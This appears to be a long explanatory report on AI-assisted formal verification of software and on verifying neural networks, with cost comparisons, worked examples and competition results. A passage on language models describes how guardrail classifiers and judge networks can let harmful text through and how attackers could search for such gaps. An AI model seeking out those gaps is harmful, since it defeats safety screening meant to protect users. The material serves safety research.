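The differences between the three kinds of property are easiest to see by imagining the same errors in the code of a messaging app.

| Error | No-crash theorem | Correctness theorem | Protocol security theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decoder writes outside its buffer | Excluded if the harness calls the decoder | Excluded | Excluded in the code it covers |
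| SHAKE returns a few wrong bytes | Possible | Excluded | Assumed not to happen |
| The app installs an old key again | Possible | Excluded only if the standard forbids it | Excluded if it would expose messages |
| Running time reveals a key | Possible | Possible | Excluded only if the model lets the attacker measure time |

A correctness theorem is stronger than a no-crash theorem about the same code. DeepMind's protocol security theorem assumes what the cryptographic projects proved, so it isn't simply a stronger version of their results. The more demanding properties have also been proved for far less software. Anthropic and Theorem covered 123 libraries with specifications taken from existing tests, while the other projects needed published standards or experts who could state what security means for one protocol.

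For the users of a messaging app, the weak property may matter as much as the strong one. An attacker can take over the app by sending a picture that exploits a flaw in its image decoder, then read messages once the app has decrypted them, without attacking the protocol. A proof that the decoder the phone runs cannot crash would prevent this attack, provided the harness calls the same functions as the app.

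## What would it cost to prove the software that matters most?

The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report proving xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel of similar size, in 102 days with AI agents. Even if both worked on it full time, that is less than 0.6 person-years, so seL4 took about 35 times as much work. The ratio falls to about 20 if we exclude the general tools that seL4's developers built along the way. Both ratios slightly overstate how much the agents helped, because Kaashoek helped to write xv6 and the pair built on Iris, a program logic that others had spent years developing.

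| Project | Code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code | People and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | 8,700 lines of C | about 200,000 | 23 | about 20 person-years |
| xv6, with agents | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1,597,440 | 240 | two people, 102 days |
| SymCrypt, with agents | 16,680 lines of Rust | about 125,000 | 7.5 | six months for one layer of ML-KEM at first, later about a week per algorithm |
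| libsignal, with agents | compiled library | about 6.5 million | – | a team, four weeks |
| 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries, with agents | compiled test programs | 180 million | – | 15 named authors |

By this measure xv6 needed ten times as much proof per line as seL4, and over 30 times as much as SymCrypt. Part of the gap comes from what the count includes. Tools generated 331,166 of the xv6 lines, including the processor description and the bytes of the kernel. Without them, the ratio is 190 lines per line of source. Another 263,801 lines concern the shell and other user programs. A further 265,349 deal with RISC-V processors and the logic in general, so a proof of a second kernel could reuse them. The rest, apart from some tests, is 724,667 lines about the kernel itself, or 109 per line of source.

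The xv6 theorem is also more detailed, covering the compiled instructions on a model of an eight-core machine, whereas the original seL4 proof covered C code on a single core. And agents write longer proofs than people. People save typing with commands that search for the next proof step, but those searches are slow to rerun, so the agents spelled out many steps. When an agent later ported the whole proof to Lean, the result was about half as long. SymCrypt's proofs are short because its functions mostly turn an input into an output, with no interrupts or other processors to handle.

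Proof length was a fair measure of cost when people wrote every line, but it is a much weaker one now that AI agents can write proofs. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs about a widely used decompression library. The proof for one function, `lzma_decode`, runs to 183,268 lines, three times the length of the Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* lists among the landmarks of formal mathematics. The proof assistant's kernel checks the `lzma_decode` proof, so nobody has to read it.

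Long proofs still take computing time. Rebuilding the xv6 development takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, and agents wait for such checks repeatedly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for their Claude subscriptions, plus the rent of several cloud machines. The work would probably cost more at metered rates. The agents read 171.8 billion tokens (word fragments) from the prompt cache, which holds text the model has already processed, and at an assumed 10 cents per million, those tokens alone would cost about $17,000. Even that is small next to two professors' salaries, so people's work now accounts for most of the cost.

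### Deciding what to prove

*Pre-QED* argues that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove to what to prove. Its example is a library that reads data in pieces:

```
open(data, n):   position := 0
read(len):       if position ≥ n, return nothing
                 if len > n, len := n          (should use n − position)
                 copy len bytes, starting at position
                 position := position + len
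```

Suppose the library's fuzzing harness opens the data, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. This never fails, so the method that Anthropic and Theorem used on the OSS-Fuzz libraries would prove the harness free of crashes. But programs normally use such a library to read data in pieces, and a program that has 64 bytes of data and reads 40 bytes twice ends its second read at byte 80, 16 bytes too far.

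The remedy in *Pre-QED* is a harness that treats its input as a list of operations and carries out any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. The rules have to exclude misuse, such as reading after closing, or the proof will fail even if the library is correct. Agents extracted the rules for 29 libraries from code and documentation. The researchers then checked the harnesses by hand and published them as open challenges, because a proof must now cover sequences of any length. A better specification therefore takes more work both to write and to prove.

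Verifiers also need a description of the code's surroundings. If the description omits something that really happens, the proof can miss a bug, and if it allows something impossible, the verifier reports bugs that don't exist. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that wrote such descriptions for parts of curl and libuv, two widely used C projects, with separate checks for each kind of mistake. Existing verifiers could then detect errors known from the projects' history. The study was small and exploratory, but it suggests that agents can take over some of this work.

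People still have to check what was proved. The main xv6 theorem rests on 4,627 lines of definitions, compared with 6,657 lines of source code. Only 1,591 of the lines of definitions specify what the system should do. The rest describe the memory, the devices and the initial disk. The total excludes 21,212 lines of processor description derived from an industry model. For SymCrypt, people had to review only about one line of formal standards for every seven lines of Rust. For a buyer, the ratio of lines that must be trusted to lines of code is a better guide to the human effort than the length of the proof.

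Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their machine model against an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. They ran 77 tests and found 35 discrepancies, most of them harmless. However, the model's disk carried out requests in order, while the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them, so the researchers had to change the model and the proof of the disk driver.

Agents were poor at choosing the concepts for a specification. For the file system, they wrote everything in terms of raw disk blocks until the researchers made them introduce files and directories. The project also had a theorem about surviving a power cut, which late in the work turned out to assume that every reboot began with a fresh disk, so it proved nothing about recovery. An agent had noted this in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4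 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that letting AI write specifications can give developers a false sense of security.

### Keeping a proof up to date

A finished proof can stop working even if nobody changes the program. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes a proof about copying memory that he wrote seven years earlier in SPARK, a language with an automated verifier. The code was still correct, but the newest version of the verifier could no longer prove it. Such tools use rules of thumb to search for proofs, and when developers change those rules, many proofs become easier but a few fail. Ochem had put off the repair for years because he knew it would take him several days to find the failed checks and add hints. An AI agent did it in about an hour, then made the proof easier to check, reducing the time limit for each step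 from 600 seconds to 120.

Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. This is also a single case, and a favourable one, because the agent could work from old code that already contained the specification and written reasons why each step held.

The xv6 project's theorem is about one compiled kernel, so any change to the source moves addresses throughout the program and breaks proofs that mention them. Few human experts would have agreed to redo such proofs after every compilation. The researchers updated the kernel 26 times. Among the 25 updates they could measure, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, because the C code had gained a new check and the specification had to change too. Together, the 25 updates used 1.8% of the project's agent time.

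Switching proof assistants has also become easier. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes porting the CompCert compiler from Rocq to Lean in six weeks with parallel coding agents. Developers are therefore less likely to be stuck with the tool they choose today.

### Software that resists specification

Large programs may cost far more to prove than their size suggests. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that effort grows with the square of the number of lines n. With seL4 as the reference:

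```
effort  =  20 person-years × (n / 10,000)²
```

For Linux, with about 40 million lines, the formula gives 320 million person-years. A hundredfold speed-up would only let the same team prove a program ten times as long. The formula is based on proofs written by humans, mainly about parts of seL4, and may not hold for AI agents. It does show why dividing a program reduces the work. If ten equal parts depend only on each other's specifications, proving all ten takes a tenth of the effort of proving the program as a whole.

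The main problem with proving web applications and business software correct is specifying what they should do, rather than their size. Cryptographers can work from published standards, but there is no standard for which posts a social network should show first or when a shop should waive a delivery charge. The people in charge may disagree, and they change their minds as customers respond. "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct," Bogdan Vasilescu of Carnegie Mellon University says in The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026).

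Old business systems are also technically hard to verify. Much of finance and government still depends on COBOL, which vendors implement so differently that each version would need its own formal definition. Researchers who tried to write one in the 1990s reported that it covered only 40% of the language.

Parts of such software can still have a precise specification. A developer can state that no customer may read another customer's invoices, or that a transfer never creates money, without deciding what the rest of the application should do. Attackers often want to break these properties.

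### The cheaper route: memory-safe languages

For most code, using a memory-safe language is a better first step than writing a proof. Google reported in November 2025 that memory errors had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, from 76% in 2019. It achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. Google argued that this works because most flaws are in new code, since people gradually find and fix the old ones. AI tools that search for flaws weaken this argument because they also find very old ones, as they did in Firefox.

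Old C code may therefore need replacing sooner than Google's approach implies. DARPA began a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) to automate the work. Translation is hard because a C pointer doesn't record how much memory it refers to or which part of the program should release that memory, and Rust code has to specify both. A translator can avoid the problem by marking code as `unsafe`, which allows operations that the Rust compiler can't check, but this gives up much of the benefit of translating. Galois' *AI + formal methods* says the company combines AI with symbolic tools to rewrite C as safe Rust in small steps. The page is the vendor's own description of its work and gives no results.

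A translation can also introduce new errors, and proving that it behaves like the original requires a formal definition of both languages. Memory safety does not prevent other flaws, such as the wrong shift in FrodoKEM, timing leaks, or a program that shows one customer another's invoice.

### What to prove first, and who pays

Proof makes most sense where a flaw would do great damage, the code is small and changes slowly, and someone can say exactly what the code should do. Cryptography meets all these conditions, and the SymCrypt and curve25519-dalek projects show that agents can already do much of the proof work.

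Parsers, the programs that read files and messages from strangers, are the next best choice, because even a proof that they never crash is useful. Programs that install updates also deserve priority, because an attacker who controls one can replace everything else on the machine, including verified software. The core specification is short: the program installs a package only if its signature is valid and it is newer than the current version. Meeting this specification would not have stopped the 2024 attack on xz-utils, the package that includes liblzma, because the malicious code reached the official release, which even a perfectly verified installer would have accepted.

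Hypervisors, which keep different customers' programs apart on a shared cloud computer, would take more work to prove. Amazon's Firecracker has about 50,000 lines, so the square formula gives 500 person-years for a proof by hand. If the savings from xv6 carried over, the proof would take 14 to 25 person-years, which a large cloud company could afford. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, is three times as long and would take nine times as much work.

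Proving the code people already use is usually better than writing a replacement. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified library for secure web connections, but few developers adopted it. To use it, they would have had to rewrite programs designed for the popular OpenSSL library.

Widely used open-source libraries have a free-rider problem, since every user benefits from a proof but no single user has much reason to pay for it. Governments are the natural funders, though so far they have mostly funded research, such as the HACMS and TRACTOR programmes in the United States and ARIA's work on guarantees for AI in Britain. Cloud companies also have reasons to pay. Amazon's engineers have found that a proof gives them the confidence to try optimisations they would otherwise consider too risky. Lean's creator, de Moura, is a vice-president at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, according to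 *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026).

Investors have put far more into start-ups. Axiom, which has about 20 employees, raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Matt Kraning, a partner at Menlo Ventures, told The New York Times (via The Indian Express) that there were "early signs" such technology could help find bugs in AI-written code, but his firm is one of Axiom's investors. Harmonic has raised $295 million, and chip makers including Nvidia are testing its product. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) reports that &Truth did not name its investors and plans to publish its basic libraries as open source. The London start-up Sequent raised only $2.2 million, according to *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026). These companies need paying customers, so they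 are unlikely to prove a volunteer's image decoder correct unless a foundation or a government commissions the work.

### How fast could this happen?

The start-ups hope to cut verification from years to hours or days, according to Metz. In *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, Atlas Computing, a non-profit that promotes the technology, expects that AI could bring widespread use "in years not decades". It also cites an estimate that verified code in one project cost only about twice as much as comparable unverified code, which would make proof affordable for many products even without AI. That estimate is hard to reconcile with seL4, whose proof cost about nine times as much as designing and writing the kernel.

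*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more cautious. It considers a speed-up of three to ten times most plausible over the next few years without a major push, and advises against attempting programs near 500,000 lines. But the xv6 project has already exceeded that speed-up in proof effort, and CryptoProver finished a small library in hours once people had written the contracts. The evidence on proving speed therefore favours the optimists.

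The sceptics' other points have held up better. Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, says his firm spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects with its own tests. Wilson sells testing as an alternative to verification, but Fonseca and colleagues also found defects in verified systems in which they had no stake. Adoption is slow too. Apple has verified its cryptographic library, and its engineers are cautious about updating it because the audits take so long. Agents can shorten only the proof part of such an audit.

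## What can be specified about a neural network?

Two conditions completely specify a routine that sorts a list: each item in the result is at least as large as the one before it, and the result contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Nobody has a comparable definition of "this image shows a stop sign" or "this reply is harmless". A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, and a specification in those terms would have to cover every position, shape and angle in which a stop sign can appear. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who had such a specification could build a detector from it and would not need machine learning.

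Some tasks are easy to specify but hard to carry out. Checkmate has a short definition, yet the best chess programs use trained networks. Seshia, Desai and colleagues note in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that ordinary specifications apply to a network trained to sort lists. But people mostly use networks for perception and language, where no complete specification exists. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) therefore recommends partial specifications, which state conditions that a correct network must meet without defining correctness.

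In an early account of the wider problem, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, start from the three things a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. They describe five challenges, mostly with examples from self-driving cars:

1. **Environment.** Nobody can list everything that matters in rush-hour traffic. If the model allows other drivers to do anything at all, the verifier reports a flood of accidents that would never happen.
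2. **Specification.** There is no formal definition of a pedestrian.
3. **System.** A network has a huge number of parameters, and some networks keep learning after their release.
4. **Computation.** Verification tools must handle systems of this size and answer questions about quantities as well as yes-or-no questions.
5. **Construction.** Designers have no established method for building a learning system that meets its specification from the start.

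More computing power would help mainly with the fourth.

### Robust and wrong

Most research on verifying networks concentrates on local robustness. For a network that assigns each image to a class, an image x and a small distance ε, the property is:

```
for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε:    class(x′) = class(x)
```

The distance is often the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, an attacker may make every pixel up to 0.01 brighter or darker, and the class must stay the same. This rules out a well-known attack in which changes too small for people to notice make a network misread an image. As *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) explains, researchers favour local robustness because it is well defined even where a functional specification is impractical or impossible. For example, they can specify it for images of stop signs without defining what a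 stop sign is.

Local robustness doesn't require the network to classify images correctly. If a network mistakes an image of a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, and makes the same mistake on every image within ε of it, the network is locally robust at that image. A network that labels every image "speed limit" is robust everywhere. Researchers can replace class(x) with a human label for x, and the theorem then covers correctness too, but only near labelled images. A camera on a moving car will almost never take a picture that matches a labelled one to within 0.01 in every pixel.

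Limiting each pixel to a small change also excludes most of what happens to road signs. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels at a sharp edge white, a change of 1, which is a hundred times the limit. Rotating it has the same effect along many edges. A sticker replaces a patch of pixels, and snow changes pixels all over the picture. Raising ε to 1 would include all of these, but every image lies within distance 1 of every other, so only a network that gives all images the same class would pass. Limiting the number of changed pixels instead would cover a small sticker but not snow. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found no consensus on what robustness to attack should mean.

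No useful classifier can satisfy local robustness at every image x, because any two images within ε of each other would then have to get the same class. A series of images, each within ε of the last, can turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign. If no step may change the class, both signs must get the same class. Definitions of global robustness are therefore looser, requiring for example that nearby inputs get similar outputs. Checking global robustness means comparing two runs, as with non-interference. According to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), most verification work still considers only local robustness.

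### Rules about meaningful quantities

Specifications are more useful when a network's inputs are quantities such as distance, speed or income. They usually take Hoare's form, in which the output must satisfy Q if the input satisfies P. Properties such as monotonicity instead concern how the outputs for two inputs relate.

| Property | Example | What it excludes | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
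| Input-output rule | If an obstacle is within 20 metres and getting closer, the command is not "accelerate" | Accelerating for any input in that range | Accelerating at 21 metres, or when a faulty sensor reports 50 metres instead of 10 |
| Monotonicity | If two loan applicants differ only in income and the poorer one gets the loan, so does the richer one | Refusing someone for earning more | Refusing everyone |
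| Fairness | Changing only an applicant's sex never changes the decision | Direct use of the applicant's sex | Use of other details that reveal it |
| Invariance | Rotating a picture by up to 10 degrees doesn't change its class | Errors caused by such a rotation alone | The same wrong class at every angle, or errors when it also snows |

Input-output rules suit controllers with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The fairness rule in the table is also a non-interference property, with the applicant's sex in place of the secret.

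A formula can describe the rotation of an image, so a specification can include it directly. Specifying the effects of weather requires a program that renders an image from a description of the scene. Seshia, Desai and colleagues propose a form of robustness in which a network must give similar outputs for images rendered from similar scenes. The renderer then becomes part of the trusted computing base, and a proof about simulated snow applies to real snow only to the extent that the simulation resembles it.

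Developers can also extract rules from a network after training. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that looks for patterns in a network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) that lead to a given output. A verifier can then prove the resulting rule. The rule describes what the network does, so a true rule may describe a systematic mistake. A person still has to decide whether the rule is desirable.

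### Guarantees about a distribution

A statistical specification limits how often a network may fail on inputs drawn at random from some distribution. *Lumos* (2025), which applies this to language models, gives the example that a response to a set of harm-eliciting prompts must be safe with probability at least 0.99. Testers draw n prompts independently, count the failures and compute a confidence interval. If they see no failures, the usual method (Clopper–Pearson) gives this bound with 99% confidence:

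```
failure rate  ≤  1 − 0.005^(1/n)

n = 1,000:         0.53%
n = 1,000,000:     0.00053%
```

The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or inner workings, so it can be done for the largest models. It rules out frequent failures on inputs like those in the sample, but rare failures remain possible. With the second bound, a service that answers ten million such prompts a day could still fail 53 times a day. The bound also stops applying when the distribution of inputs changes, as when a car tested in summer is driven in winter.

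For security there is a worse problem, the same one as with conventional testing: attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

### Why language models are harder

Text has no equivalent of the small change made to an image by slightly brightening a pixel. Changing "take two tablets" to "take ten tablets" alters one word and could kill someone, while two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) calls a workable and meaningful definition of nearby text an open problem.

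The outputs are just as difficult to specify. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens, so nobody can list the harmful ones. Harm also depends on who is asking and why. A phishing email is harmful if the user plans to send it, but useful for training bank staff to recognise one.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, leave the definition of harm to an oracle, which may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. They bound the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. A model writes one token at a time, so its possible replies form a tree, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities on the way there. Their algorithm searches for openings that the oracle labels harmful and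 adds up their probabilities. If it finds two separate openings with probabilities 0.0001 and 0.00003, the model gives a harmful reply at least 0.013% of the time, whatever the rest of the tree contains. The search is guided by a direction in the model's activations associated with harm. If that direction is a poor guide, the bound is weaker but still correct.

This method finds harmful replies that are too rare to appear in random samples. But a lower bound can show only that a model is unsafe, not that it is safe, and it covers a single prompt. The method also assumes that a reply with a harmful opening is harmful however it continues. If the oracle classifies a phishing email as harmful, a reply that quotes the email and then explains its warning signs also counts as harmful.

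Kezins and colleagues examined guardrail classifiers, separate networks that screen the prompts or replies of a language model. They trained three of them and fed each one 10,000 toxic texts. For each text they recorded the numbers in the classifier's last hidden layer, which gave a point in a space of many dimensions, and then they drew boxes around these points. Their specification requires the classifier to flag every point in a box as harmful. The last step of the classifier is a weighted sum, followed by a function that rises with the sum, so the lowest score in a box has an exact formula:

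```
lowest sum  =  Σ min(w_i · l_i, w_i · u_i) + b
```

Here w_i is the weight of coordinate i, l_i and u_i are the ends of the box along that coordinate, and b is a constant. For all three classifiers, every arrangement of boxes contained points that the classifier would let through.

This is weak evidence of a flaw. The researchers rotated the boxes to fit the data, but a box in hundreds of dimensions has vastly more corners than there were texts, so much of it is far from any known example. They also couldn't turn a point back into text, so they don't know whether any real prompt leads to the failures they found. A successful proof would have been weak too. For the largest classifier, based on Llama-3.1-8B, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful texts set aside for testing. The proof would also have covered only the last step, not the layers that turn text into points.

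Another approach is to write the rules in ordinary language and have a model translate them into logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that leading models produce well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time, but that many of these formulas miss the intended meaning. For example, a model might translate the rule "ask the user before deleting a file" into a formula that requires only that some approval come before every deletion, so a single approval would cover all later deletions. A verifier could prove that an agent follows this formula even if the agent deletes files the user never agreed to delete.

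### A second network as the specification

Xie and colleagues propose training a second network to recognise the thing that nobody can define. If f is the network that drives the car and g is a specification network trained to detect stop signs, the property becomes:

```
for every image x:    if g(x) = "yes" then f(x) = "decelerate"
```

The formula is now precise, and a verifier can try to prove it for every possible image, including images no camera has taken. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the standard format for such problems cannot express a property of several networks at once, so tools need some adaptation. Xie and colleagues modified an existing verifier and tried it on very small networks. For traffic signs, they used 16 × 16 pixel images and replaced the driving networks with simple classifiers that had three layers of 12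 neurons. They proved that these classifiers always agreed when the specification network detected a given sign. For handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case but one, where it ran out of time.

The traffic-sign result is surprising because "every image" includes random noise, and two separately trained networks would normally disagree on some of it. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains the agreement. The property would also be true if the specification network never detected the sign, much as any program satisfies a specification whose precondition is impossible. Users of this method should therefore check that the specification network detects what it is meant to detect.

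A proof of the stop-sign property would show that f brakes whenever g detects a sign, but f could still fail to brake for a stop sign that g misses. If g misses 1% of the stop signs on the road, f fails to brake for at most that 1%. This bound is useful if g is more accurate than f. But then the developers could also put g in the car and brake whenever either network detects a sign, which guarantees the same property without any proof about f. The proof is most useful when g is too slow or too large to run in the car, or when a regulator supplies g as a reference, as Xie and colleagues suggest.

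Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two don't share errors. Even so, g becomes part of the trusted computing base, and nobody can audit its learned weights as they could a proof assistant's kernel. For a language model, the second network would be a judge that flags harmful replies, and the theorem would be that the model never writes a reply the judge flags. An attacker could then look for harmful replies that the judge does not flag.

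### Specifying the whole system instead

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest avoiding the problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the network. A car must keep a minimum distance from other objects whenever it is moving, which is easy to write down and doesn't mention pedestrians, pixels or networks:

```
always:    if the car is moving, distance to every object > Δ
```

A parked car satisfies this rule, so a usable version must also require the car to reach its destination. It needs assumptions about other drivers, because one who cuts in can make a careful car violate the rule. The proof must also account for errors by the network that detects objects. In their later work, Seshia, Desai and colleagues derived constraints on a network's inputs from the rule for the whole car, but they describe these constraints as guidance on where to search for failures, not as a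 specification of the network.

Formal specification suits language models that act through conventional code. The rule "No payment leaves the account without the owner's approval" is precise because a payment is a call to a program, which can be checked regardless of what the model wrote beforehand. A chatbot that only gives advice makes no such call, so its developers still have to define what counts as a harmful reply.

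## How do neural-network verifiers work, and where do they stop?

A neural-network verifier takes a network's weights, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output. It then tries to prove that every allowed input meets the condition, or to find one that doesn't. Unlike the copy routine, a typical image classifier performs the same fixed sequence of steps on every input, so a verifier doesn't need a loop invariant. The difficulty comes from the non-linear steps between the weighted sums, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU):

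```
ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
```

A unit is active if its input z is positive, and it then outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. If no unit changed state over a range of inputs, the network would be a single linear formula over that range, and its highest value would be easy to find.

### One small network, three methods

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and two units:

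```
y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
```

This is the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. There are three ways to derive a limit on y from the formula.

**Interval arithmetic** records the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and y ≤ 2. This bound is true but too loose, because it adds two maxima that occur at different inputs, x = 1 and x = −1.

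**Linear bounds** keep the connection with x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line that joins its end points, which is (x + 1)/2. The corresponding line for ReLU(−x) is (1 − x)/2. When we add the two lines, x cancels:

```
y  ≤  (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2  =  1
```

**Splitting** treats the two signs of x separately. If x ≥ 0, only the first unit can be active, so y = x ≤ 1. If x ≤ 0, only the second can be active, so y = −x ≤ 1.

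Intervals and linear bounds can fail to prove a true property because they allow combinations of values that never occur together. Splitting every unit gives the exact answer for a ReLU network, but each unit whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases. With 300 undecided units, there can be 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many for any computer to check.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

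A cleverer method can avoid most of those cases on many networks, but probably not on all of them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every such problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

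Their proof turns a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find values of the variables that make every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not c" is 1 − c, and one unit can evaluate a clause with terms p, q and r:

```
clause  =  1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r))
```

If all three terms in a clause are 0, the result is 0. If at least one is 1, the input to the unit is at most 0 and the result is 1. A few extra units handle inputs between 0 and 1. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the total can reach n only if some choice of values makes every clause true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

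The theorem concerns the worst case, so networks trained for practical tasks may be much easier to verify than ones that encode a logic puzzle.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tried their method, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid others. The developers of ACAS Xu had used a table of more than 2 GB to choose the advice, which was a problem for certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that together took up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units and uses five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, to score five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

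Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts with values that may violate some inequalities and repairs the violations one by one. Reluplex also lets a unit's output temporarily differ from the value its input should produce, and repairs the mismatch in the same way. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units was enough to resolve the rest.

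They tested ten properties, some of them on most of the networks:

- They proved for 42 networks that the system never answers "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead.
- A limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks. Four more networks ran out of time.
- For one network, Reluplex found an input on which the advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already hinted at this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.
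- Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks with a result. The developers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because they tend to repeat their previous advice, so in this case the specification was at fault.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between the tested points. The proofs can rule out such faults, but they take much longer as the region they cover grows, because more units can be either active or inactive. Proving local robustness around one input took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and four hours for a distance of 0.1.

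### Combining bounds with splitting

Modern verifiers use linear bounds to settle most cases cheaply and split units only where the bounds are too loose. This approach is known as branch and bound. A slightly harder example shows why it helps. Suppose we want to prove that z ≤ 0.6 for every x between −1 and 1, where

```
z = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½)
```

The first unit has the same upper line as before, (x + 1)/2. The network subtracts the second unit, so an upper limit on z needs a line *below* that unit. Any line of the form a·(x − ½) with a slope a between 0 and 1 will do:

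```
z  ≤  (x + 1)/2 − 2a(x − ½)

a = 0:     z ≤ 1
a = 1:     z ≤ 3
a = ¼:     z ≤ 0.75
```

A slope of ¼ gives the best limit, but it is still above 0.6. The verifier therefore splits the first unit:

```
x ≤ 0:     both units are inactive, so z = 0
x ≥ 0:     z ≤ x − 2a(x − ½), and a = ½ gives z ≤ 0.5
```

Both limits are below 0.6, which completes the proof. The verifier never had to split the second unit, because when x ≤ 0 its state follows from the first unit's, and when x ≥ 0 a single line bounds it tightly enough.

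A large network has many layers, so the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of its weight, which leaves a linear formula in the values of the layer before. It repeats this until the formula contains only the inputs. The whole procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Many tools first look for a counterexample by repeatedly nudging an input in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation.
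2. The verifier computes linear bounds and adjusts the slopes to tighten them. If the bounds prove the property, it stops.
3. Otherwise it splits an undecided unit and computes new bounds for both cases.
4. It discards every case that the bounds settle and keeps splitting the rest, until no case remains, it finds a counterexample or time runs out.

The leading tool of this type is α,β-CROWN. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β for extra parameters used to account for each split's conditions, such as x ≥ 0, when computing the bounds. The tool runs on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once.

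### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs competing tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 tools were entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN came first in the 2026 main track, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on some of the problem sets.

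| Networks | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16, classifies photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
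| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

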